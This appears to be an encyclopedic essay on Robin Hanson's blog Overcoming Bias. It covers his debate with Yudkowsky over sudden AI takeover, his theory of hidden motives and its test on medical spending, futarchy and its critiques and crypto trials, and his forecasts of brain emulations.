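# Overcoming Bias as Robin Hanson's solo blog, 2009 to 2022

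## How a group blog became Robin Hanson's own

Overcoming Bias is a blog about why people believe and do what they do, and about what their descendants might become. A few dozen writers shared it when it began in November 2006. From early 2009 it belonged mostly to one of them, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. He kept it on its own website through 2022 and moved it to the newsletter platform Substack in 2023. In the years before the move, he developed his arguments that people hide many of their real motives, even from themselves, and that governments should let betting markets choose their policies, a scheme he calls futarchy. He also argued that software copies of human brains, or "ems", could one day run the economy, and that alien civilizations may already be spreading through space far out of sight. He disagreed with his former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky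 about AI, arguing that no single project was likely to take over the world suddenly.

### Physics, AI, then economics

Hanson earned a physics degree in 1981 and master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science in 1984, then moved to California to work on AI. According to his CV, *Robin D. Hanson*, he did machine learning research at Lockheed from 1984 to 1989. He then worked at NASA's Ames Research Center until 1993 on Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that new evidence should revise. When he later argued about AI, he had written AI software professionally, but his firsthand knowledge of the field dated from the 1980s and early 1990s. He then earned a PhD in social science at Caltech and joined George Mason University in 1999.

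Hanson's hobby all this time was designing institutions. Midas Oracle's *Robin Hanson*, a page on a blog about prediction markets, reproduces a description he wrote of himself, in which he calls these markets his best idea. A prediction market trades assets whose payoff depends on a future event, so their prices act as forecasts. Hanson helped set up an early one inside the hypertext company Xanadu in 1990. From 2001 to 2003 he was a principal architect of the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA to forecast events in the Middle East. In 2003 the press and several senators attacked the project as betting on terrorism, and it was dropped. Hanson got tenure in 2005, which left him free to blog. He thinks the uproar tipped the decision in his favor, because his colleagues liked seeing senators denounce him.

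### Who wrote it, and when

The group blog had a narrower theme than Hanson's later solo blog. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, the writers wanted to bring their beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and the comfortable belief that one has already corrected for both. Most posts came from Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007. According to Overcoming Bias' *Monthly Archives* (2008), he took a break in August 2008 because his posts took too long to write and left him too little time to recover.

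At the end of 2008, Hanson seemed to be the one about to leave Overcoming Bias. In *Whither OB* (2008), Yudkowsky told readers that Hanson planned to post less after the two of them had held a long-awaited argument about AI. Yudkowsky also planned to stop posting daily. He saw three options for the blog: find about seven people who could each write one good post a week, turn the site over to its community, or close it and keep the archive. Readers objected to Hanson's plans, and one commenter accused him of leaving "the Hansonians to their fate at the hands of the Yudkowskyites".

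The argument about AI ran through November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) later collected the posts. The two men disagreed about whether one AI project with a tiny share of the world's resources could improve itself enough within weeks to take over the world, an event both called "foom". Yudkowsky thought an AI that could redesign itself might do it. Hanson thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so one team rarely gets far ahead of everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose team built tools to help it build better tools. The team introduced the mouse in 1968, but Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later. Neither man persuaded the other, and they argued the question again in person in 2011. The 2013 collection, which runs to more than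 700 pages, closes with a technical report in which Yudkowsky still makes his case.

Yudkowsky then left, and in February 2009 he used his old posts to seed a new community site, LessWrong. The original plan was to promote the best LessWrong posts to Overcoming Bias, but the two sites soon separated. On Midas Oracle, the blogger Chris Masse wrote of a "purge". Hanson replied that there had been none. He said Yudkowsky moved because he wanted to build a community with software that let readers vote on comments, and that Yudkowsky had asked to take his old posts with him, which no other author had done.

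Hanson wrote alone for the next three years, then confessed to an addiction in Overcoming Bias' *This Is A Group Blog Again*. He was proud of five and a half years of posts and doubted that he would have had more insights by blogging less, but friends and colleagues wanted him to gain influence, and he had come to agree. He thought his insights would matter little unless he packaged them in a form that others would build on, so he planned to write a book while Katja Grace and Robert Wiblin, two younger writers he admired, helped keep the blog going. Overcoming Bias also lists Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts in the 2008 debate. In 2013 Hanson decided that his work habits had changed and took the blog back. "Solo" is therefore slightly inexact for 2009 to 2022, since others helped with the blog for perhaps a year in the middle.

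Hanson remained the author when the blog moved to Substack. Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, had pressed for the move, and in Bet On It's *Who Should Switch to Substack?* he wrote of "leaning on" Hanson to make it. In his notice at Overcoming Bias, Hanson joked about the delay, saying he was also behind in clothes, music and furnishings, and slow to accept the smartphone. Some readers were glad to get posts by email or on their phones. The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that the switch had wiped out the tags, the browsing by month and the lists of posts by author, and another reader asked what had happened to the comments on the AI debate. Losing old comments matters on this blog because Hanson asks readers to correct him.

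### Short posts, bets and requests for criticism

*Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011) quotes the blog's description of itself as being about "honesty, signaling, disagreement, forecasting, and the far future". Signaling here means behavior that serves to show others a quality they can't easily observe, such as loyalty or wealth. In a typical post of a few hundred words, Hanson takes something familiar or very remote and asks what standard economics implies about it, such as who gains, who competes with whom, and what the incentives reward. He often ends with a question. In one post from the 2008 debate, he listed fifteen factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest, and left a sixteenth line open for readers' suggestions. Yudkowsky sent a batch, and Hanson added many of them to the post.

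He presents this as a method, saying in the self-portrait that he beats hard on new ideas, seeks out critics, and gives his allegiance "only to those still left standing". The comment rules served the same end by asking people to stay under 500 words and normally to appear no more than twice among the ten most recent comments. In later years he also ran many Twitter polls and built posts on the answers. These polls measure the opinions of his followers, which limits what anyone can conclude from them about the public.

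Bets were the other test, because someone who stakes money on a claim has a reason to be accurate that someone merely stating it lacks. Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) describes a change that Caplan credits to Hanson. Caplan had grown up thinking that only fools bet, but came to think that intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs are frauds. A reader replied that willingness to bet depends on a person's taste for risk as well as on confidence. That seems right, so refusing a bet is weak evidence of bad faith, though accepting one still shows that someone means what they say.

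Hanson's short posts could leave claims unsupported. In one well-known post he listed a series of claims such as "school isn't about learning" and "medicine isn't about health", and said that he would argue only for the one on politics that day. Some readers asked for the missing support. Another replied that the post was a summary and that the details were in his other posts. Both had a point, and anyone who judges one of Hanson's ideas by a single post will probably misjudge it.

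In 2012, Hanson described his posting pace as near-daily. The monthly counts in the *Overcoming Bias* entry on ooh.directory, a directory of blogs, add up to 122 posts in 2022, or one every three days. Readership during the solo years is harder to estimate. Yudkowsky (2008) put traffic at around a quarter of a million pageviews a month when he was posting, and Hanson's *About* page on Substack claims "tens of thousands of subscribers". But the first figure comes mostly from before the solo years and the second from after them, and pageviews can't be reliably converted into subscribers.

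### The outside view, and near and far thinking

Much of what Hanson wrote in these years relies on the outside view, forecasting a case from the record of similar past cases rather than from its own details. The standard illustration is a story told by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. His team expected to finish writing a school textbook in about two years, but it took eight. One member, when asked, had recalled that many comparable teams never finished and that the others needed seven to ten years.

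Hanson tried something similar on AI in August 2012, in a short post called "AI Progress Estimate". He guessed that in the twenty years since he had worked in the field, research in his own corner of it had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate the whole distance would take two to four centuries, and he concluded that at least one century probably remained. The estimate is easy to follow, but also easy to attack because it depends entirely on the pace staying constant. Using the outside view also means deciding which past cases are similar. When Hanson offered Engelbart as the precedent for self-improving AI, Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier occasions when, as he saw it, a takeover of the world had succeeded. He meant events on the scale of the origin of life and the arrival of the human brain. The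 two men's precedents lead to different forecasts, and the outside view has no rule for choosing between them.

Hanson used the distinction between near and far thinking to explain many things, including why people resist such forecasts. He took it from the construal level theory of the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who found that people picture close things in concrete detail and distant things in abstract outline. Distance can be a matter of time, space, social ties or probability. Hanson stressed that far thinking also makes people overconfident, because simple theories feel certain when the messy details are out of sight.

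Hanson's January 2009 post "Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias" applies the near-far distinction to arguments. People see their own opinions from near, as the product of particular evidence and reasoning, but see other people's opinions from far, as the product of fixed traits such as ideology or self-interest. Each side knows in the abstract that the other has reasons too, and assumes that it has already allowed for this. So both remain confident, and neither learns much when an intelligent person disagrees. This is a plausible account of ordinary quarrels, but it goes well beyond the experiments it draws on. It is also awkward for Hanson, whose favorite subjects are very far ones, and who titled another post "Doubting My Far Mind".

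### "This Is the Dream Time"

"This Is the Dream Time", a post from September 2009, shows most clearly how far ahead Hanson was willing to look. He starts by calculating that if income doubled only once a century, which is very slow by modern standards, it would double ten thousand times in a million years. That is growth by a factor of about 10 to the power 3,000, while the galaxy holds only some 10 to the power 70 atoms. Growth on anything like today's pattern must therefore be brief.

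Hanson then argues that people today are rich because income has lately grown faster than population. Most groups have fewer children as they get richer, but some do not. Unless a strong central power prevents it, those groups will eventually make up most of the population and grow until income per person falls back near subsistence. He expects the distant future to resemble the distant past in some ways, with slow change and many scattered cultures whose people behave in ways that suit their circumstances. The present is different because wealth cushions mistakes and change comes too fast for anyone to weed out bad ideas. People can therefore hold false beliefs and values that do not help them survive, and can act on them enough to change the course of history. Hanson calls this period the dream time, and he imagined that our descendants would set their grandest stories in it.

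The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The step to subsistence is weaker, since it requires high-fertility groups to maintain their habits and retain their children for a very long time, and children often leave. A value can also be bad for survival and still worth having, so a reader could accept the whole forecast and conclude that the dream is worth protecting. Hanson was still pursuing the subject in October 2026, when he was posting mainly about "cultural drift" (Hanson, 2026), his name for the worry that modern societies change their values with too little feedback to correct mistakes.

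### A skeptic inside AI safety

With these interests, the blog was close to the small field of AI safety from the start, and its guest writers became more involved in the field. Grace founded AI Impacts, a project known for surveying AI researchers about when they expect machines to match people. Wiblin became an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, an organization that steers people toward careers on large global problems, including AI risk. Shulman became a researcher on advanced AI and digital minds. They stayed on speaking terms with Hanson. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists a conversation on AI risk that he and Grace recorded in May 2023, one of several he held that spring with people more worried than he was.

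The AI risk field also funded Hanson's dissent. In April 2016, staff of the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, interviewed him about his doubts and published a summary, *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016). Two months later, the foundation made a three-year grant from its budget for risks from advanced AI, which it described in *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016). The grant totaled $277,435, including $12,910 added in July 2017, when the university raised its charge for releasing Hanson from teaching.

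The money was for studying a world in which AI arrives through the steady accumulation of software tools and no single actor controls it. Hanson had first written the plan in 2015 for another funder, the Future of Life Institute. According to George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, he would spend the first year collecting models of software costs and developer productivity, the second applying them to AI systems near the human level, and the third writing up the results, perhaps as a book. Open Philanthropy valued the careful analysis in *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book on brain emulations, and believed that nobody else would fund the work, though it did not think the scenario was necessarily the most likely one.

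Its main reservation was that advanced AI might turn out very different from other software. That worry looks well placed, since the leading AI systems of the following decade came much more from training large neural networks than from accumulating hand-written tools. Hanson's 2022 CV does not list the book. The closest entry is a 2020 paper with Keller Scholl, which looked for an automation revolution in two decades of American jobs data and found no evidence of one yet.

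## Hidden motives and government by betting markets

*The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which Hanson wrote with the writer and software engineer Kevin Simler, provides the missing support for "medicine isn't about health." The elephant is the selfish side of human motivation, which most people half know about and would rather not discuss. Futarchy, Hanson's scheme for government, is older than the book but addresses a related problem. If people often fool themselves about why they favor a policy, their sincere opinion of what it will do isn't a good guide, and Hanson would rather rely on people who lose money when they are wrong.

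### How a motive comes to be hidden

Simler and Hanson start from competition within groups. People win friends, partners and status by looking good to others, so natural selection favored those who tried to look good. But groups also punish open selfishness. A man who visits a sick colleague to be seen gets credit for kindness but loses it if he mentions that motive, so he does best by having the motive and hiding it.

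The next premise is that people hide unflattering motives best when they are unaware of them. A conscious liar has to keep two stories straight and may look nervous, but someone who sincerely believes he is kind has neither problem. So people tend to stay unaware of their less flattering motives and notice better ones, which are often part of the real reason they act.

The last premise is about institutions such as schools, hospitals and charities. They need people's money and time, so those that serve what people really want will outgrow those that serve only what people say they want. Few donors check how much good a charity does per dollar, which makes more sense if they mainly want to look generous than if they mainly want to help. Employers likewise ask for degrees unrelated to the job, although most graduates soon forget much of what they learned. According to the book, they do so because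 a degree shows intelligence, diligence and a willingness to conform.

A degree is a useful example of signaling because it involves no lie. A signal works when people who lack the quality it shows find the behavior too hard or too expensive. A lazy student, for example, will often fail to finish a degree. The graduate really is diligent, may have loved the course, and never has to think about signals. Unlike a liar, who asserts what he believes is false, a person with a hidden motive believes the incomplete account he gives of his reasons.

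These premises are plausible, but together they show only that some hidden motive is probably at work. The book's argument requires that motive to be a large one in ten areas of life, from laughter to religion. The novelist John Lanchester, who reviewed the book for *The New Yorker*, liked the part on education but thought the book took a useful argument too far. How far the argument holds depends on the evidence in each area, and Hanson has had to defend it hardest on medicine.

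### Medicine as the test case

When someone fell ill in a small band of foragers, those who brought food and sat with the patient showed their loyalty, and rivals could see that the patient had allies. Simler and Hanson think people still buy a lot of medicine to show that they care and to feel cared for. If they are right, people would keep buying it past the point where it improves their health. This prediction is about marginal care, the extra treatment that some people get and similar people don't. In their book, Simler and Hanson ask whether $7,000 of medicine a year leaves people healthier than $5,000 does, and they accept that vaccines, emergency medicine and obstetrics save many lives.

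The best-known test is the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the United States in the 1970s. Researchers randomly assigned families to different insurance plans, so later differences in health should come from differences in coverage. The plans ranged from free care to one in which a family paid for nearly everything until it had spent $1,000, or about $5,000 in today's money. About 7,700 people took part for three to five years. Those with generous plans used 30 to 40 percent more medical care and, on Hanson's reading, ended up no healthier. Their eyesight improved, which Hanson credits to glasses. Of about 30 other measures, only blood pressure showed a statistically significant improvement, and with that many measures, one such result could easily be luck.

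In April 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked this reading. He took Hanson to be claiming that medicine doesn't work. He answered that the share of heart attack patients who die within 30 days fell from 20 percent in 1995 to 12.4 percent in 2015. Better sanitation can hardly explain that drop, he argued, because these patients already had the disease. He added that in the RAND data, blood pressure improved most among the poor and among people whose pressure was already high. Treatment should help those groups most, and there is no reason to expect a chance result to appear in them.

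His best point is about statistical power, meaning whether a study is big enough to detect the effect one should expect. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people. About 17.5 percent of those with the new coverage took diabetes drugs, against 12.5 percent of the others. Such drugs lower a standard measure of blood sugar by about one percentage point, so five extra users in every hundred people should lower the group's average by 0.05 points. The study's margin of error was 0.1 points either way, so the result would have been the same "no effect" even if the drugs worked exactly as doctors believe.

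In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson replied that Alexander had refuted a view Hanson doesn't hold, that all medicine is useless. Someone with that view would have proposed cutting all of it, but in 2007 he had proposed cutting it in half. In a later comment, which Alexander reprinted in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Hanson added that each kind of study has its own margin. In regional comparisons, for instance, the margin is the treatment that high-spending places give and low-spending places don't.

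Hanson also criticized a study that Alexander thought strong. The US tax authority had fined 4.5 million households for lacking health insurance, and it randomly chose 3.9 million of them to receive a letter urging them to buy it. Over the next two years, the death rate among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64 was 0.06 percentage points lower in the group that got letters. Hanson looked up the five other age ranges the researchers had tried, and only one of them gave a result that passed the usual 5 percent significance threshold. According to Hanson's *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Alexander was then ready to set the study aside.

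The same post relies on an experiment with free hospital insurance in the Indian state of Karnataka. Hanson says hospital use rose by 74 to 400 percent with no overall gain in health. But the percentages he quoted from the study measure how often people used the insurance. Families can go to hospital without using it, so the increase in hospital care may have been much smaller.

Alexander apologized at the end for having doubted what Hanson's position was. He called it "not too far away from mine", though he still disagreed about the insurance studies. That disagreement matters for policy because, before cutting medicine in half, one would want to know that the second half does little, and the experiments show only that nobody has clearly detected its effect.

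### What could refute a hidden motive?

Even if Hanson is right that extra medical care does little for health, it doesn't follow that people buy it to show they care. An insured patient pays little or nothing for one more visit, so textbook economics predicts some visits of little value. Fear, or trust in doctors, could also explain them. The RAND experiment therefore tests his claim about health but provides little evidence about motives.

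Asking people doesn't settle it either, because the theory predicts that they will sincerely deny the hidden motive, so the evidence has to come from what they do. If showing care drives demand, people should spend more on treatment that others can see than on equally useful treatment that nobody sees, and they should take little interest in which hospital has the lowest death rate. It would count against the theory if people bought just as much treatment in secret, or quickly gave up a treatment on learning that it does nothing. A defender could always reply that the patient is signaling to himself, but if the theory allowed that, it would no longer predict much.

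### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

*The Elephant in the Brain* treats politics the same way, claiming that people hold strong opinions on little information because those opinions show loyalty to their side. Futarchy would let such voters choose goals but not the means of reaching them. In a 2023 interview on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Hanson described democracy as a system that combines both values and information. He thinks it combines information badly, and he would replace only that part.

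In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2007) assumes that democracies fail largely because they don't gather the available information, that speculative markets gather it better than any other known institution, and that people can tell afterward whether a nation has been rich and happy or poor and miserable. To support the second assumption, he cites evidence that markets came closer than major polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets also beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales 6 times out of 8, though eight forecasts is a very small sample.

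In *Futarchy*, his short manifesto for government by betting markets, Hanson rejects the simpler option of putting experts in charge because he expects them to serve themselves and soon to stop being the people who know most. In a betting market, people who know little either stay out or lose their money and then stop betting.

An ordinary prediction market isn't enough for this purpose. Most such markets forecast events without estimating the effects of a given action, according to notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) from a conversation with Hanson. A decision market does estimate those effects, because its bets count only if someone makes a particular choice.

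Under futarchy, elected representatives would first define national welfare as a number and appoint agencies to measure it. They might begin with GDP and add lifespan, leisure or the state of the environment. Anyone could then propose a policy for a fee. Hanson's example is $100,000, repaid tenfold if the policy passes. People would trade an asset in two markets, and its payout would depend on the later welfare figure. Trades in the first market would be void unless the government adopted the policy, and trades in the second would be void if it did. If the price was clearly higher in the first market, the policy would become law.

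Suppose the index runs from 0 to 100 and the asset pays a dollar per point. It trades at $62 in the market conditional on the policy and at $58 in the market conditional on its absence. A trader who expects the index to reach 70 under the policy buys at $62. If the government adopts the policy, she makes $8 if the index reaches 70 and loses $7 if it reaches only 55. If the government doesn't adopt the policy, she gets her $62 back, so traders in the first market need to think only about futures that include the policy. The four-point gap between the two prices is the traders' joint estimate of how much the policy would add to the index.

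One test Hanson suggests for "clearly" is that the gap average at least twice the spread between buying and selling prices in each of two consecutive weeks. If each spread is one point, a gap of four passes easily. The policy then becomes law and every trade at 58 is void, so nobody learns whether that price was right.

### Rich traders and crude measures

A billionaire who wanted to block this policy could keep selling the first asset until its price fell below 58. Hanson replies that other traders profit by buying underpriced assets, and that together they have far more money than any one person. When they can't tell which way a manipulator is pushing the price, they can allow for the average push, so manipulation adds noise without a steady bias. The money that manipulators lose also attracts better-informed traders. Laboratory experiments by Hanson and his colleagues fit this account.

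The reply is weaker for bets that can become void. If the billionaire succeeds, the government drops the policy and he gets all his money back. The traders who bought from him at 57 also get their money back, so they earn nothing for being right. He loses money only if they outspend him and the policy passes. Hanson discusses a similar problem, in which a trader favors a proposal that nobody else will support. He answers that there is always some chance that others will join the trader before the deadline, but concedes that trading costs might eliminate the incentive.

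People can also tamper with the outcome that settles the bets. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists recent scandals at commercial betting sites, including manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. The betting site Polymarket refers disputed outcomes to a vote of token holders, and Fortune (2026) reports that a few large holders often decide the vote. Hanson would have several agencies measure welfare separately and would use the median of their figures.

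Futarchy still needs a measure of welfare. Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist, doubts that anyone can separate values from beliefs cleanly enough for futarchy to work. Hanson would have representatives start with something like GDP and gradually adjust it by looking at real or imagined choices that it gets wrong. They could include things that are hard to measure, such as the beauty of city centers as judged by independent commissions, because traders can tolerate a noisy measure as long as it isn't biased. He also proposes a veto on any policy that a market clearly estimates would lower welfare as the law will define it a year later. Anyone who spots a flaw in the current definition could then bet that representatives will fix it.

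Hanson admits that futarchy would also reward policies that raise the measure of welfare without raising welfare itself, and notes that businesses have the same problem when they pay managers by results. But a business that picks a bad measure can go bankrupt while its competitors carry on, and a country has no such protection. A company also has a much easier measure available, its share price, which makes companies a more natural place to try futarchy first.

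### When the higher price belongs to the worse policy

The most technical objection is that an accurate market price can still lead to a bad decision. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight illustrated this with a real market about the war in Ukraine. Its prices implied an 18 percent chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone and a 5.4 percent chance if it didn't. Part of the gap might reflect the danger of the zone itself. Another part might arise because a declaration would suggest that NATO's leaders were bold enough to do other dangerous things.

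The same thing can happen with the prices of 62 and 58. Suppose the coming years will bring a boom or a slump, with equal chances. Without the policy, the welfare index would be 72 in a boom and 52 in a slump. The policy is a bad one and takes off four points either way. Ministers have private information about the economy, however, and adopt expensive policies when they expect to afford them. They adopt this one in 70 percent of booms and 30 percent of slumps. Adoption is therefore good news about the economy, and the correct prices are

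with the policy: 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 48 = 62

without it: 0.3 × 72 + 0.7 × 52 = 58.

A reader who treated the gap as the policy's effect would expect a gain of four points but get a loss of four, even though no trader made a mistake.

Hanson saw this problem early. In a 2007 paper, he wrote that it arises when the people deciding know more than the traders, and he proposed either letting the insiders trade or letting prices make the decision at a clearly announced time. Under the second proposal, the ministers in the example would make no decision that could reveal what they know.

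In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight argued that putting the market in charge doesn't solve the problem. In one example, people bet on whether each of two coins would land heads. The organizers flip whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes, and void the bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. A is slightly more likely to land heads, but B is the better bet if other people may find out which kind of coin it is before the close. Its price will rise and the bet will pay if it always lands heads, while buyers will get their money back if it always lands tails, because its price will collapse.

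Bolton Bailey then ran this case on the betting site Manifold, as described in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025). The organizers would reveal the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Traders priced B far above A until the reveal, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right afterward, as Hanson's argument would suggest. Dynomight answered with a version in which the market might end on any day without warning, so that B could still be overpriced when the choice was made.

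In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in both versions. He says the problem arises only when traders set prices, then information arrives, and then someone decides. His advice is "Don't do that." If the right moment to decide is uncertain, a new market could open before each possible moment, with waiting as a third choice.

This seems right for coins, but governments can't control when news arrives. The design's two-week price average also guards against a brief accident or a manipulator, but leaves two weeks for information to arrive. Hanson later advised using a short period and paying for information just before that period starts.

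Random choice would help more. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a 20, the bets count and a coin flip makes the decision. On any other number, all bets are void and the decision maker does as he likes. This removes the bias, but someone must be willing to let a coin decide one case in twenty. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less demanding version, which is to reject at random about 5 percent of the proposals that would otherwise pass. Hanson says this protects the price conditional on rejecting the policy, but leaves the price conditional on adopting it open to bias.

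### Trials in politics and crypto

Conditional markets have been a source of political advice since at least 1996, when prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, implied that Bob Dole was a weak Republican candidate against Bill Clinton. The markets had no power over the nomination, which Dole won.

Cryptocurrency projects later gave betting markets real power over decisions. Many of these projects are run as DAOs, "decentralized autonomous organizations" whose members usually govern a shared treasury by voting with tokens, so whoever owns the most tokens can dominate. MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, replaces the vote with two markets. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* explains that traders bet on what the project's token will be worth if a proposal passes and if it fails. The token price replaces national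 welfare as the measure of success, so nobody has to define welfare. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen teams have put proposals through this system.

In October 2025 the markets rejected a proposal to sell $6 million of new MetaDAO tokens to two venture capital firms at a discount of about 30 percent, which would have diluted existing holders by 7 to 8 percent. According to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*, traders exchanged about $879,000 over the proposal before it failed. Futarchy should be good at stopping this kind of insider bargain. Nobody can know whether the project would have done better with the money, because the deal never went through.

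Trading on MetaDAO proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Six new projects raised $18.7 million through the platform. These figures measure demand for the platform, not the quality of its decisions, and much of that demand may come from people who want to buy new tokens.

A more mundane weakness showed in 2026, when traders approved an offer to buy out holders of the ZKFG token at up to 15 cents per token, but nobody carried it out. It took three attempts to pass a workable proposal, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes*. Hanson's 2007 paper had warned that a proposal must make clear what counts as carrying it out.

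AI forecasters could be inexpensive traders for markets this thin. There is little evidence yet on how well they answer conditional questions. Such evidence is hard to collect because forecasts can be scored only for the option people actually choose.

### Why organizations don't want to know

Few organizations use decision markets, which is odd if they are cheap and promising. Hanson explains this through his work on hidden motives. Organizations say they want forecasts to help them decide well, but the people in them also want to look loyal, protect their projects and justify decisions they have already made. His 2007 paper cites case studies in which governments consulted academics mostly to legitimize policies they had already chosen. A market open to anyone is much harder to steer than an adviser. A manager whose project is late can usually blame bad luck, but not if a public price had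 shown the delay coming for months.

There are also more ordinary explanations. Gambling laws have long made real-money markets difficult, as Hanson stresses, and MetaDAO's pseudonymous founder told Blockworks that he had underestimated "just how much friction" people face in learning how futarchy works. Play money avoids the gambling laws, and Servan-Schreiber says an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago showed that prediction markets don't need real stakes. Play-money markets inside companies are therefore a fairer test of Hanson's explanation. He is probably right about companies' motives if they drop accurate markets soon after the prices embarrass someone senior, and probably wrong if they mostly drop markets that forecast badly or confuse employees.

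## Emulated brains and expanding aliens as forecasts of the far future

Betting markets suit questions that will soon have answers, since few traders would tie up their money for a century. For the far future, Hanson relied on theory. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumed one new technology, software copies of human brains, and used standard economics to work out what the resulting world would be like. In 2021, he and three co-authors used a model with only three adjustable numbers to estimate how much of the universe aliens already hold and when our descendants might meet them.

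### One new technology, then ordinary economics

An em, short for emulation, has to behave as the person it copies would. In Voices in AI's *Episode 60*, Hanson lists three technologies needed to make one: a way to scan a brain in enough spatial and chemical detail, a model of each kind of brain cell that turns incoming signals into the right outgoing ones, and cheap, fast, parallel computers to run all the cell models together. Nobody has to understand how the brain produces thoughts, just as someone can copy a program to a new machine without being able to read its code.

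Hanson supposed that ems become cheap sometime in the next century or so, and worked out who would earn what, who would do the work and how fast the economy would grow. He set aside the questions most earlier writers on ems had asked, such as whether ems would be conscious or whether a copy of you would be you. His forecast is conditional on ems becoming cheap, so evidence that they are unlikely makes his conclusions less useful but doesn't refute his reasoning.

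He starts with wages. Suppose an em lawyer earns $100 an hour and the hardware to run her costs $10. Whoever can make another copy gains $90 an hour, so people keep making copies until em lawyers' pay barely covers the hardware. "This Is the Dream Time" had also predicted a return to near-subsistence incomes, but only if some groups kept having large families for a very long time. Copying ems would lower incomes to that level much faster. Subsistence for an em means computer time and energy, so Hanson expects poor ems to work most of the time without hunger or sickness, and to have good entertainment and a comfortable retirement.

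Copying also lets every employer hire the best lawyer. Hanson compares this to recorded music, where a few performers get most of the attention because everyone can listen to them. He expects most ems to be copies of the few hundred most productive people. Early scans would probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would give up their biological lives. Employers would first want people at the peak of their careers, but soon they would want younger people, who can learn new kinds of work. Hanson foresees a lot of resistance when employers ask to scan children.

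Software runs faster on a faster computer, and Hanson estimates that a typical em would think about 1,000 times as fast as a human. At that speed, a one-second delay in a conversation feels like 17 minutes, so ems who work together would crowd into a few dense cities. Biological humans could no longer earn wages, but they would start out owning all the land and shares and could live off their investments. They could not manage those investments in detail, because a human who slept for eight hours would miss about eleven months of em time.

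### Why the economy might double in a month

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that the em economy would double every month, while today's world economy doubles about every 15 years. A fortune that grew at the same rate as the em economy would increase about 4,000-fold in a year.

The first of his two arguments is that machines can already make machines quickly. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took just as long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. Factories today can't multiply at that pace because the supply of workers grows too slowly, but an em economy could manufacture its workers too.

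His second argument comes from growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson fitted three modes to estimates of world output since two million BC. In his fit, output doubled about every 220,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 900 years under farming. The rate for industry alone works out to a doubling about every 6 years, though the world economy as a whole has grown more slowly. Each mode was therefore well over a hundred times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between one and five weeks, depending on whether the starting figure is 6 or 15 years. In the book, Hanson gives a range of a week to a month and uses a month.

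This applies the outside view to only two past cases. The figures for ancient populations are also rough, and scholars derived some of them from their own assumptions about growth. Hanson had interpreted much the same history more cautiously in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years.

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources to any essential task that ems did badly, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. He wrote that obstacles might delay the em era, but a city or nation would have a strong reason to try to overcome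 them because success could let it quickly dominate the world.

Hanson's reply is a good answer to Caplan's near-zero probability. It does less to support the figure of a month, because mines, power plants and chip factories would all have to keep up, and the slowest of them would limit the speed. It seems reasonable to expect a big acceleration from workers that can be copied, but any estimate of its size is close to a guess.

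### Docile workers and their owners

Caplan's most damaging objection is about who gets copied. Hanson describes em life by analogy with human life, but he also says that employers will choose a tiny sample of humanity. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson's post *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes Caplan as saying that, in that case, "at least 90% of Robin's details are wrong."

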